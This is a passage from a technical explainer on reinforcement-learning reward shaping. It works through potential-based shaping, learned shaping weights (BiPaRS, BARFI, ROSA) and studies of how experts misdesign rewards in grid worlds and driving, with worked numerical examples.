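To see why, take a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Discount each shaping reward and add them up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

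The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms in γ²Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so does every later pair. Only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to nothing. If the run does end, the designer makes the first term zero by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. The expected return of a policy π therefore changes from J(π) to

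J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so every policy loses the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which are best, stays the same.

For the cyclist, let Φ be 100 minus the distance to the goal in metres, and 0 at the goal, where the run ends. On the direct ride the shaping rewards are now 18, 16, 14, 12 and −80. Discounted, they come to 18 + 14.4 + 11.34 + 8.748 − 52.488 = 0. On the loop they are 18, 16, −22 and −20, and the discounted total for each lap is also 0. Both totals equal −Φ(s₀), which is 0 because the starting potential is 0.

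| What the cyclist does | Return without shaping | Return with the bonus for approaching | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 6.6 | 88.5 | 6.6 |
| Circles forever | 0 | 110.5 | 0 |

A designer could avoid the large penalty on the last step by giving the goal its natural potential of 100, but that would break the guarantee. Suppose a ditch crosses the direct route 20 metres before the goal. A cyclist who rides straight on falls in at the fourth step, which ends the run with no reward for the task, while the way round takes ten steps. If the ditch keeps a potential of 80 and the goal a potential of 100, falling into the ditch returns 52.5 (0.9⁴ × 80) and the safe route returns 38.7 (0.9¹⁰ × 100 + 0.9⁹ × 10). With both potentials set to 0, the ditch returns 0 and the safe route 3.9, the same as without shaping.

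The original theorem avoids this problem by treating the end of a task differently. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, gives the definition with no exception for any state when γ is below 1. Formally, the agent stays in the goal state forever and receives (γ − 1)Φ(goal) at every step. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100, that is −10 per step, for a discounted total of −100, which exactly cancels the potential the agent gained by arriving. A program that stops the run at the goal also stops these negative rewards, so the designer has to replace them by setting the terminal potential to 0. Time limits need similar care, because a run that stops partway leaves a term that depends on where the agent was at that point.

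Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a shaping reward that lacks this form may make a worse policy score best. A designer who knows the environment well may still succeed with another kind of hint, as Popov and colleagues eventually did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation (2022)* later described all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

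### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns how policies rank. Designers, though, add shaping to speed up learning, and how much it helps depends on the choice of Φ. The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there, written V\*(s). For the cyclist, V\* is 10 when the goal is 20 metres away, 9 at 40 metres, 8.1 at 60, 7.29 at 80 and 6.56 at 100. With these potentials, and 0 at the goal, every step of the direct ride earns 0 in total. Turning back from 80 metres to 100 earns 0.9 × 6.56 − 7.29, or about −1.4, so the agent can recognise the mistake from the next reward. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) notes that this potential makes the optimal value of every state zero.

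A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) points out this circularity and proposes using the agent's own current estimate of the values as the potential. More often, the designer guesses the potential, perhaps from the distance to the goal. For an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. A good guess therefore speeds up learning, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

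Even the choice of zero point matters. Suppose the designer sets Φ to minus the distance, which differs from the earlier potential only by a constant until the run ends. A cyclist who stays 100 metres from the goal now gets 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10 points per step, and one who drifts 5 metres further away still gets 5.5. The ranking of policies doesn't change, because these points add up to the same total over a whole run for every policy. But an agent that has so far learned only from the next few rewards still gets points for riding away.

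A potential can also guide the agent the wrong way. In a standard test problem, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine. To build up speed, it must first reverse up the hill behind it, away from the goal. If the potential depends on distance to the goal, reversing earns less reward than pushing forward, so the shaping steers the agent away from the only manoeuvre that works. The shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent may take longer to find it than it would without shaping. *Keeping Your Distance* reports that simple rewards based on distance to a goal often fail because the agent gets stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

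*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta et al., 2023) studied this kind of harm systematically and found settings in which potential-based shaping often made performance significantly worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing about an agent that stops training before it finds the best policy, as nearly every agent does in practice. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists preserving the best policy as only one of three properties that a designed reward should have, along with being easy to interpret and informative enough to speed up learning.

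The theorem also takes the original reward as correct. Potential-based shaping avoids adding a new mistake to the reward, but it cannot correct an existing one. For example, if a lifting arm is rewarded for holding a cube at the right height and nothing in the reward discourages jerking, a jerky hold still ranks high after shaping, and the shaping may help the arm learn it sooner.

These limits may help explain why the method is not used more in robotics, despite its guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards with no such guarantee. It also reports that earlier studies of potential-based shaping mostly used grid worlds or other small systems. Another likely reason is that some hints are hard to express as a potential. For example, "avoid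 sudden movements" concerns how the robot gets from one state to another. A designer may also want this hint to affect the final behaviour, in which case it is part of the goal and belongs in R.

Sometimes a better learning algorithm makes the hint unnecessary. The 1998 bicycle program used one neural network to balance and another to steer towards a target 1,000 metres away. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach (2024)* describes a single agent that, some 20 years later, learned to do both without shaping.

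### Hints that change during training

A fixed potential reflects what the designer knew before training, but better information often becomes available as the agent learns. In the methods that Bahrpeyma reviews, the source of guidance changes along with the agent. Some use the agent's improving value estimates, as Adamczyk and colleagues do. Others reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, a bonus that fades as the states become familiar. Still others use advice that people give during training, or advice from a large pretrained model. The review compares twelve families of methods and separates those that add a hint to the task reward from those that replace it. Ng and colleagues' theorem covers only added hints that use a fixed potential.

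Changing the potential can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling, and the guarantee depends on that cancellation. Suppose a state has a potential of 20 when the agent arrives, and the designer's program lowers it to 15 before the agent leaves. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 20 points for arriving and loses only 15 for leaving, so it keeps 5 points that have nothing to do with the task. The shaping rewards still cancel if the program uses the same potential for each arrival and the departure that follows it, even if it uses a different one on the next visit.

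This is harder to arrange in modern systems. Many store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so the buffer can mix rewards calculated from old and new potentials. Many also rescale rewards during training. Bahrpeyma examines when the guarantees still hold under these practices, and regards it as an open question how quickly a shaping reward can change without making learning unstable.

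Other methods keep the designer's hint but learn how much weight to give it, based on whether it improves the agent's return on the original task. Gupta and colleagues proposed one such method to remedy harmful shaping, and Hu and colleagues (2020) had earlier trained agents to use helpful hints and ignore misleading ones.

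## Hu et al. 2020: learning how far to trust a hand-written hint

A designer who adds a hint to a reward has to put a number on it, even when the hint is only a rule of thumb. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the example of Doom, a shooting game in which the designer might reward picking up objects and penalise losing health or ammunition. The designer has no rule for deciding whether a pickup should earn 0.1 points or 10, and will probably have to try many versions. A designer who doesn't know the game well may also reward the wrong things.

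Earlier researchers on shaping mostly studied how to construct a good hint, and assumed that the agent should use all of it. Hu and colleagues start with a hint that somebody has already written, perhaps badly, and their method learns during training how much of it to use.

### A weight on the hint

The method multiplies the hint by an adjustable weight. The agent trains on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

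Here r is the true reward, f is the hand-written hint and z is the weight, which can differ for every state s and action a. A weight of 1 leaves the hint as written, a weight of 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses it, so that a bonus becomes a penalty. Suppose f gives an agent in Doom 1 point for picking up ammunition. A weight near 1 might suit an agent that has almost run out, and a weight near 0 one that has plenty. A small neural network with parameters φ computes the weights.

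Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop improves the policy on the modified reward r̃. The outer loop runs the new policy, measures the true reward it earns, and adjusts φ to increase it. Hu and colleagues call the method BiPaRS, for bi-level optimisation of parameterised reward shaping.

This is a case of the reward design problem that Singh and colleagues set out. The candidates are all the rewards of the form r + zf, and the designer judges them by the true return. Setting z to 0 everywhere gives back the true reward, so the best weights can't do worse than having no hint. BiPaRS adjusts the weights by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to them would raise the true return fastest. This takes much less computation than trying every candidate, but it may not lead to the best weights.

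### Why the outer gradient is hard to compute

The weights don't appear in the true reward. They affect the true return J only by changing the policy that the agent learns, so the gradient has two factors:

dJ/dφ = dJ/dθ × dθ/dφ

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. The first factor describes how the true return changes with the policy, which ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates. The second describes how slightly different weights would have changed the trained policy. Calculating it exactly would require tracing the effect of the weights through every training update, so Hu and colleagues propose three approximations.

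In an invented example with one decision, action A earns a true reward of 1 and action B earns 0. A bad hint adds 2 points for B, weighted by z, so B earns 2z in training. The policy chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The gradient of the expected training reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2z). With z = 1 this is −0.25, so an update with a step size of 1 moves θ to −0.25 and p falls to 0.44, which means the hint has made the agent less likely to choose the better action.

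The *meta-gradient* method calculates how the weight affected this single update. A slightly higher z would have lowered θ, at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The true return rises with θ at a rate of 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.25. The true return therefore falls by about 0.12 for each unit of z, so the outer loop reduces z. Once z is below 0.5, the inner loop starts to favour A. If z reaches −1, the hint subtracts 2 points for choosing B, and the inner gradient at p = 0.5 is 0.75. This is three times its value without the hint, so the bad hint now helps the policy learn to choose A.

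This calculation treats the policy before the update as fixed, although earlier weights helped to produce it. The *incremental meta-gradient* method keeps a running record of how all earlier weights have affected the policy. That should be more accurate, but it requires second derivatives, and the computation per update grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters, compared with linear growth for the plain meta-gradient method. To run the incremental version on a simulated humanoid, Hu and colleagues had to shrink the policy network and leave out the second derivatives.

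*Explicit mapping*, which takes the least computation of the three, avoids differentiating the updates. It gives the weights to the policy network as an extra input, so it is easy to compute how the policy's output changes with them. But this only measures how the current network responds to different weights as input, and a policy trained under those weights might behave differently.

### A helpful hint and a conflicting one

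The first experiments used cartpole, a standard test problem in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart along a track. A run ended when the pole tilted more than 12 degrees, the cart went too far from the centre, or 200 steps had passed. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 at every other step. The hint gave 0.1 points for each push towards the side on which the pole was leaning, which helps bring the cart back under the pole. The agent chose the exact force in the continuous version of the task but could only push left or right in the discrete version.

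Every agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm. Hu and colleagues compared their three methods with plain PPO, which had no hint, naive shaping, which adds the hint to the reward as written, and dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which converts any hint into a potential. Each agent trained for 1.2 million steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

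In the discrete version, plain PPO levelled off at about 170 steps, while the methods that used the hint came close to the maximum of 200. In the continuous version, the gap was small. The weights all started at 1, and there the meta-gradient method raised their average to 1.5 and the incremental method raised it to 1.8. Both increases were correct because the hint was useful. But naive shaping also did well, so the adjustable weights added little when the hint was good.

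The second group of experiments used five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The true reward was the standard one for each robot, which mostly pays for moving forwards. The hint was

f = w(0.25 − average torque)

Torque is the turning force at a joint, so this hint rewards gentle movement and penalises forceful movement. Hu and colleagues chose a w between 10 and 100 for each robot so that the hint would have about the same scale as the true reward. They expected the hint to conflict with the true reward, because a robot that uses little force will probably move slowly.

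The clearest result, averaged over 10 runs, came from Hopper, the one-legged robot. Both meta-gradient methods did far better than the rest, and explicit mapping came next. With the meta-gradient methods, the robot's average torque first fell and then rose again. Hu and colleagues think the agent followed the hint until low torque turned out not to help. The baselines they name are naive shaping, DPBA and an algorithm that treats the torque limit as a constraint. All three use the limit in some form, so beating them shows that adjusting a conflicting hint is better than following it, but not that the robot did better with the hint than it would have without it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the hint made the tasks harder and that their scores may fall short of the best published ones.

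### Harmful, random and mixed hints

Hu and colleagues then returned to cartpole with a deliberately harmful hint that subtracted 0.1 points whenever the agent reduced the pole's tilt. Naive shaping and DPBA performed poorly throughout training. In the continuous version, explicit mapping eventually reached about 130 steps and the two meta-gradient methods about 180, close to plain PPO without the hint. In the discrete version, the meta-gradient methods did better than plain PPO. The average weights had become negative, which turned the penalty for correcting the tilt into a bonus.

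This is an impressive recovery, but the harmful hint was essentially the helpful one with its sign reversed. It contained just as much information about how to balance the pole, and a weight of −1 was enough to turn it back into the helpful hint. The method would likewise help a designer who gets a sign wrong, but not one who rewards something irrelevant, because no weight can make an irrelevant hint informative.

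For the tests with the harmful hint and with random hints, Hu and colleagues also raised the learning rate of the weights to 50 times its value with the helpful hint, so that the weights would move quickly away from 1. They chose this rate knowing that the hint was bad. A designer might not know that, and the paper doesn't report how well one rate works for both helpful and harmful hints.

In a follow-up test, new agents trained on the harmful hint with the weights from the previous test already in place. They learned much faster than the first agents, which had lost time while the weights were still wrong, and their policies were better than plain PPO's.

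In another test, the hints were random numbers between −1 and 1. The weighted methods did better than naive shaping and DPBA. Explicit mapping reached about 170 steps in the continuous version, and all three weighted methods reached about 150 in the discrete one. Plain PPO had reached 170 in the discrete version without a hint, so the weights reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Random hints are hard to correct because two nearly identical situations can have opposite hints.

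On the continuous task, a simpler alternative that learns a single weight for the whole hint learned faster and better than all the other methods, with both the helpful and the harmful hint. This is the strongest evidence against the full method. Each hint was either good everywhere or bad everywhere, so a different weight in each state had no benefit, and the full method's weights had varied only slightly between states. A single weight is also easier to learn, presumably because every step of every run provides evidence about the same number.

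To test whether separate weights are ever useful, Hu and colleagues made the hint helpful in only half the states. Correcting the pole earned 0.1 points when it leaned to the right and lost 0.1 when it leaned to the left. This time the full method did best, and the single weight did worse than it had before. The weights from explicit mapping also changed considerably with the position of the cart and the angle of the pole. The evidence for separate weights therefore comes mainly from this one experiment, in which the hint was designed to require them. Real hints may well be mixed in this way, since a rule of thumb often works in some situations and fails in others. But for a designer who only wants to know whether a hint helps overall, a single weight is the better place to start.

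### What the outer loop needs

In all these experiments, the outer loop could measure the true reward. In cartpole, falling over counted as failure, and for the robots, the benchmark's reward defined success. The experiments show that a bad hint can hinder learning, and that an agent can recover if a correct measure of success is available. They don't test goals stated in words. Nobody can write down the true reward for "clean the house", so a designer would have to use a proxy. The outer loop would then adjust the hint to raise the proxy, even where the proxy was wrong.

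It might even remove something the designer wanted. The torque hint came from safety research, where the torque limit was a constraint the robot had to satisfy. Hu and colleagues state that they cared only about the true reward, and their methods led Hopper and another robot, Walker2d, to use more torque. That was a success in their experiment, but it would be a failure for a designer who wanted a gentle robot and had expressed this in the hint but not in r.

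The true reward also has to arrive often enough to measure. Cartpole, like balancing the bicycle, gives a useful signal from the start. In the maze with 20 junctions, the outer loop could not distinguish a good hint from a bad one until the hint, as written, had led the agent to its first escape. Hints matter most when the true reward is this rare, but the experiments didn't include such a task.

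Unlike potential-based shaping, BiPaRS has no theorem showing that it preserves the best policies, as Bahrpeyma notes. No method in Bahrpeyma's review both chooses an added hint by its measured effect on the true return and provably leaves the best policies unchanged, though Bahrpeyma sees no formal reason why one couldn't. The review also reports that DPBA, the potential-based method in the comparison, lacks the guarantee its inventors claimed. Its poor results with the harmful hint are therefore not a fair test of the original theorem.

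Hu and colleagues hope that their approach will free engineers from tuning rewards, but in their own experiments they still had to set the scale of the torque hint for each robot and the learning rate of the weights. Their more modest claim, that the learned weights can help a designer understand the problem, seems better supported. If the average weight on a hint becomes negative, the designer has good reason to look at that hint again.

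### Learning the whole reward

Later research kept the two loops but changed what the outer loop adjusts and how. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), the outer loop adjusts the entire training reward. The method, BARFI, weights the true reward as well as the hint, and adds a third term learned from scratch. It also learns the discount factor and penalises high values, which favours rewards that let the agent learn good behaviour while looking only a few steps ahead.

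Gupta and colleagues criticise methods that trace the effect of the reward through only one or a few updates, because such methods can miss where training eventually leads. BARFI instead starts from a converged policy, which the next update leaves unchanged. If the training reward then changes slightly, the policy has to move until the update is zero again, and BARFI uses this condition to work out how far it moves. Suppose raising the reward parameter φ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the update, and raising the policy parameter θ by 0.1 subtracts 0.4. Then θ has to rise by 0.05 to bring the update back to zero. With thousands of parameters, the same calculation involves inverting a very large matrix, which BARFI approximates using an amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters.

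Hu et al. tested the method on cartpole and on the car that must reverse up one hill to climb another. The good hints rewarded the actions that a successful policy would take. The bad cartpole hint rewarded the actions of a poor policy, and the partly good hint for the car rewarded high speed.

| How the agent used the hint | Cartpole, good hint | Cartpole, bad hint | Car, good hint | Car, partly good hint |
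|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added as written | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Converted to potential-based form | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases, though adding the hint as written was at least as good when the hint was good. With potential-based shaping, the good cartpole hint failed and the bad one succeeded, because these hints depended on the agent's actions and the original theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state. Converting the good hint into a potential-based one turned its reward for good actions into a small penalty. If a recommended action earns a bonus of 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that takes recommended actions twice in a row receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

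In another test, on a grid, the agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the central square on the way. It could therefore earn more by circling through the centre, as the cyclist did by riding in loops. BARFI learned to penalise entering the central square. Like BiPaRS, it could do this only because it was given the correct reward for reaching the goal.

### Doing without the hand-written hint

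Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, removed the hand-written hint. Their system, ROSA, has one agent that learns the task and a second, the Shaper, that learns to give it extra rewards. The Shaper receives the same reward as the first agent, plus a bonus when the first agent visits unfamiliar states. It loses a fixed amount of reward each time it switches the extra rewards on, which discourages it from using them where they don't help.

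At each step, the Shaper subtracts the reward it added at the previous step, adjusted for discounting. The extra rewards therefore cancel over a run, much as they do in potential-based shaping, and Mguni and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma credits ROSA with a proof of convergence under the paper's assumptions, which is a weaker guarantee than preserving the best policies exactly in general.

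In a maze where an easily reached exit gave a reward of 0.5 and a more distant one gave 1, ROSA learned to place rewards along the path to the better exit. It also clearly outperformed the incremental version of BiPaRS on cartpole. Mguni and colleagues could compare the two on only that one of their four larger tasks, because BiPaRS needs a hand-written hint and the other three tasks had none. Somebody must still set ROSA's penalty for switching by hand, and in a test on a simple grid, ROSA worked well only when that penalty was between about 0.01 and 0.1.

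Two papers from 2026 deal with the outer gradient in opposite ways. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it without second derivatives. Their algorithm updates the reward and the policy together, and adds a penalty when the policy falls short of the best one for the current reward. They prove that it converges to a point where no small change to the reward gives a first-order improvement, though this may not be the best reward overall. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. The worst-case bound on the number of samples is very loose, since halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 1,000.

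Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the gradient in the outer loop with an evolution strategy. It tries a batch of candidate rewards, scores the policy each one produces, and draws the next batch from around the most successful, so it needs only a total score for each policy. They also had a different aim, which was to find rewards whose policies still worked when conditions changed. The agents trained in one simulated environment, and the scores came from 25 others with altered physical properties such as friction or mass. In new test environments, the average score for Hopper rose from 622 with ordinary training to 1,674.

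Some of that gain may come from training many policies and keeping the one that scores best, which would probably help even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated this effect from the effect of changing the reward. They also tested only tasks with dense rewards.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes* takes the two-loop idea to language models, which often receive a single score for a whole response.

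The method in this 2025 paper spreads the score for a whole response over its tokens (words or parts of words), using estimates of how much each token contributed to it. The outer loop uses Bayesian optimisation, another search method that needs only scores, to choose how to weight those estimates. The score for the whole response is a learned model's prediction, so if the model scores a response wrongly, spreading the score better cannot correct the error.

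An outer loop that needs only one score per policy could in principle use a person's judgement where no formula exists, so it could work with goals stated in words. But the evolution strategy tries 60 candidates in each of 100 rounds, which means scoring up to 6,000 policies on 100 runs each. A person replacing the formula would have to watch up to 600,000 runs.

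## Setting the weights and checking the reward before training

Most designers have no outer loop to correct their weights, so they train an agent, watch it and adjust the reward themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had trained driving agents how they chose their rewards. The teams behind eight papers answered, and all eight had used trial and error.

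A designer who works this way may get a reward that works only with the algorithm and settings used in the trials. The policy that earns the most reward may also do something other than the task.

### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied both problems in Hungry Thirsty, a grid world with food and water. It is a modified version of the one Singh and colleagues had used to search for the best reward. As in the original, each meal prevents hunger for one step, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and the task metric is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. A run lasts 200 steps. At every step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

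Booth and colleagues chose each number in their reward functions from nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded functions that obviously made drinking forever the best policy, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. Then they changed one setting, such as the discount factor, and trained ten more. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training.

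Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of all pairs of reward functions that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 scored 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that a reward function that did better than another at 0.99 also did better at 0.8 only 53.5% of the time. The other comparisons of discount factors and learning rates scored between 0.04 and 0.12.

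Some of this disagreement may be noise, because with only ten agents per reward function, chance differences between runs push the score towards zero. Booth and colleagues checked the most extreme cases by training 1,000 more agents on each. One function gave −1 in every state except "neither", which earned 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.8, its agents averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger, compared with about 13,000 at 0.99. The largest differences were therefore real, but the reruns don't show how much of the low agreement across all 5,196 functions came from chance.

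Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 reward functions written by hand, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The rankings for PPO and A2C scored 0.25, and every other pair scored between −0.08 and 0.13. Agents trained on one reward function averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 steps with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

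These results affect comparisons between algorithms. If a researcher tunes a reward while using a new algorithm, and an older algorithm then does worse on the same reward, the older one may be worse or the reward may suit the new one better. Like Knox and colleagues, Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the one a designer tunes to help an algorithm learn.

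### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Those who finished in the top ten got a $10 bonus. The first 12 people struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

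Each participant tried about four reward functions. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the task metric itself, yet 97% of participants added hints. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the task. When the food and water were in the closest corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in the farthest corners, only 47% did, so 16 of the 30 experts had written a reward that failed to specify the task in at least some layouts.

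Many had also tuned their reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. The threshold was fairly low, at 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, or four steps per run, but some gaps were much larger. One participant dropped a reward that averaged 138,092 such steps with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

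### Good states and good totals

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest why so many rewards were invalid. Most of them (83%) judged how good each state was and gave better states higher numbers. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which was best, −1 to being both, which was worst, and 0.3 to being only hungry, which seemed fairly good by comparison. Each number looks sensible, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a fairly good state it can stay in forever may be worth more than an excellent one that takes effort to reach.

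A rough estimate shows when this happens. Another participant's reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, and 1 for being neither. The value for being only thirsty hardly matters here. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and almost never thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 per step.

An agent that does the task walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and walks back for a drink. If it gets thirsty on the way to the food, it turns round, because it can't eat while thirsty. If the food is n steps from the water, the agent arrives without being thirsty with probability q = 0.9ⁿ. It then eats for about 10 steps before getting thirsty, so an average round trip includes 10q steps of eating. The walk out takes an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … steps, with n terms, which equals 10(1 − q). The walk back takes the same number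 of steps, and the agent is hungry and thirsty for all of them.

With n = 9, q is 0.39. A round trip then has 3.9 steps of eating, 6.1 on the way out and 6.1 on the way back, and the average reward per step is

(3.9 × 1 + 6.1 × 0.5 + 6.1 × (−0.05)) / 16.1 ≈ 0.41

This is less than the 0.5 for staying at the water, so the agent that does the task earns less reward than the one that never eats.

The steps on the way out earn the same reward as steps spent at the water, so they don't affect which policy wins. Only the steps of eating and the thirsty steps back matter, and they come in the proportions q and 1 − q. Staying at the water therefore wins when the reward for being hungry only is higher than

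q × (reward for neither) + (1 − q) × (reward for hungry and thirsty)

| Steps between food and water | Average reward for doing the task | Average reward for staying at the water | Staying wins if "hungry only" earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The estimate ignores discounting, the 200-step limit, the time spent drinking and brief moments of thirst at the water, and it compares only two policies. It still agrees with what Booth and colleagues found when they calculated the best policy exactly. This reward works on the four-by-four grid when the food and water are three steps apart, but when they are nine steps apart, the best policy is to stay hungry but not thirsty.

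For the participant who chose −1, 0.3 and 1, the limit at nine steps is −0.23, so even a reward of 0 for being hungry only would have been too high. The limit is this low because the penalty for being hungry and thirsty is large, and an agent that goes for food incurs it throughout the trip back. The participant who chose 0.5 warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but only 30% of participants made any such remark. The task metric gives 0 whenever the agent is hungry, thirsty or not, and 1 otherwise, so the limit is q and the metric is safe at every distance.

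### Eight checks

A designer can do this kind of arithmetic before training anything. Knox and colleagues applied their eight sanity checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

1. Look for hints mixed into the goal. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded a way of driving as well as its results, for example by paying the car to overtake or penalising it for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 in detail, and none explicitly separated the hints from the true reward.
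2. Take two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way, and calculate their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.
3. Work out how much risk the reward makes worthwhile, and compare it with the risk people accept. None of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver before driving scored better than staying parked.
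4. If a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, calculate the return with and without that behaviour. In one racing game, the cars failed to take the fastest line partly because the reward paid them to stay in the middle of the track.
5. List the outcomes that people care about and check that each appears in the formula. One reward for crossing intersections covered only time, collisions and arrival.
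6. Check whether two terms measure the same thing. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car.
7. Ask why each number has changed. Changing a reward because it measures the outcome badly is fine, and so is tuning a separate hint. Changing the goal itself to help an agent learn is not.
8. Write down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and what ends a run. Only one of the ten papers had described all of this thoroughly.

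The fourth check needs a trained agent, but a designer can do the other seven with pen and paper. The last one matters because the return from lifting a cube depended heavily on whether success ended the run, and a reader can't repeat the second or third check without that information.

### What a crash costs

The reward for crossing intersections shows how to calculate the acceptable risk. Isele and colleagues had published it in 2018. The car loses 0.01 points at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing covers 20 metres and takes four seconds, or 20 steps. The three outcomes then have these returns, without discounting:

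- A successful crossing earns 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway earns −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1.
- A car that doesn't move until the 20-second time limit earns −100 × 0.01 = −1.

Suppose the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes. Driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashes on up to one trip in six therefore scores at least as well as one that stays where it is. At that rate it completes about five crossings for every crash and covers only 110 metres between crashes. The most cautious of the nine rewards breaks even at about one kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that even drunk teenage drivers crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

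Another of the rewards gives points for speed. At its ideal speed of 5 metres per second, the car earns 9.8 points for every metre it drives. A crash loses the car 10 points, plus 1 for leaving the lane, which cancels out just over a metre of driving. On a 125-metre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 601.5 and a car that never moves scores −50. Training on this reward would still discourage crashes somewhat, because a crash ends the run and the car misses the points for the rest of the route, which come to 612.5 at the halfway point. This loss shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination.

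A much larger collision penalty would fix the ranking. In the intersection example, if the penalty were about 18,000 points instead of 10, driving would score the same as staying put at one crash in 10,000 crossings. With crossings of 20 metres, that is still one crash every 200 kilometres. But an untrained car crashes often, so a penalty that large would soon teach it not to move. This may be why designers choose such small penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They leave it to later research to show that this works.

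### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

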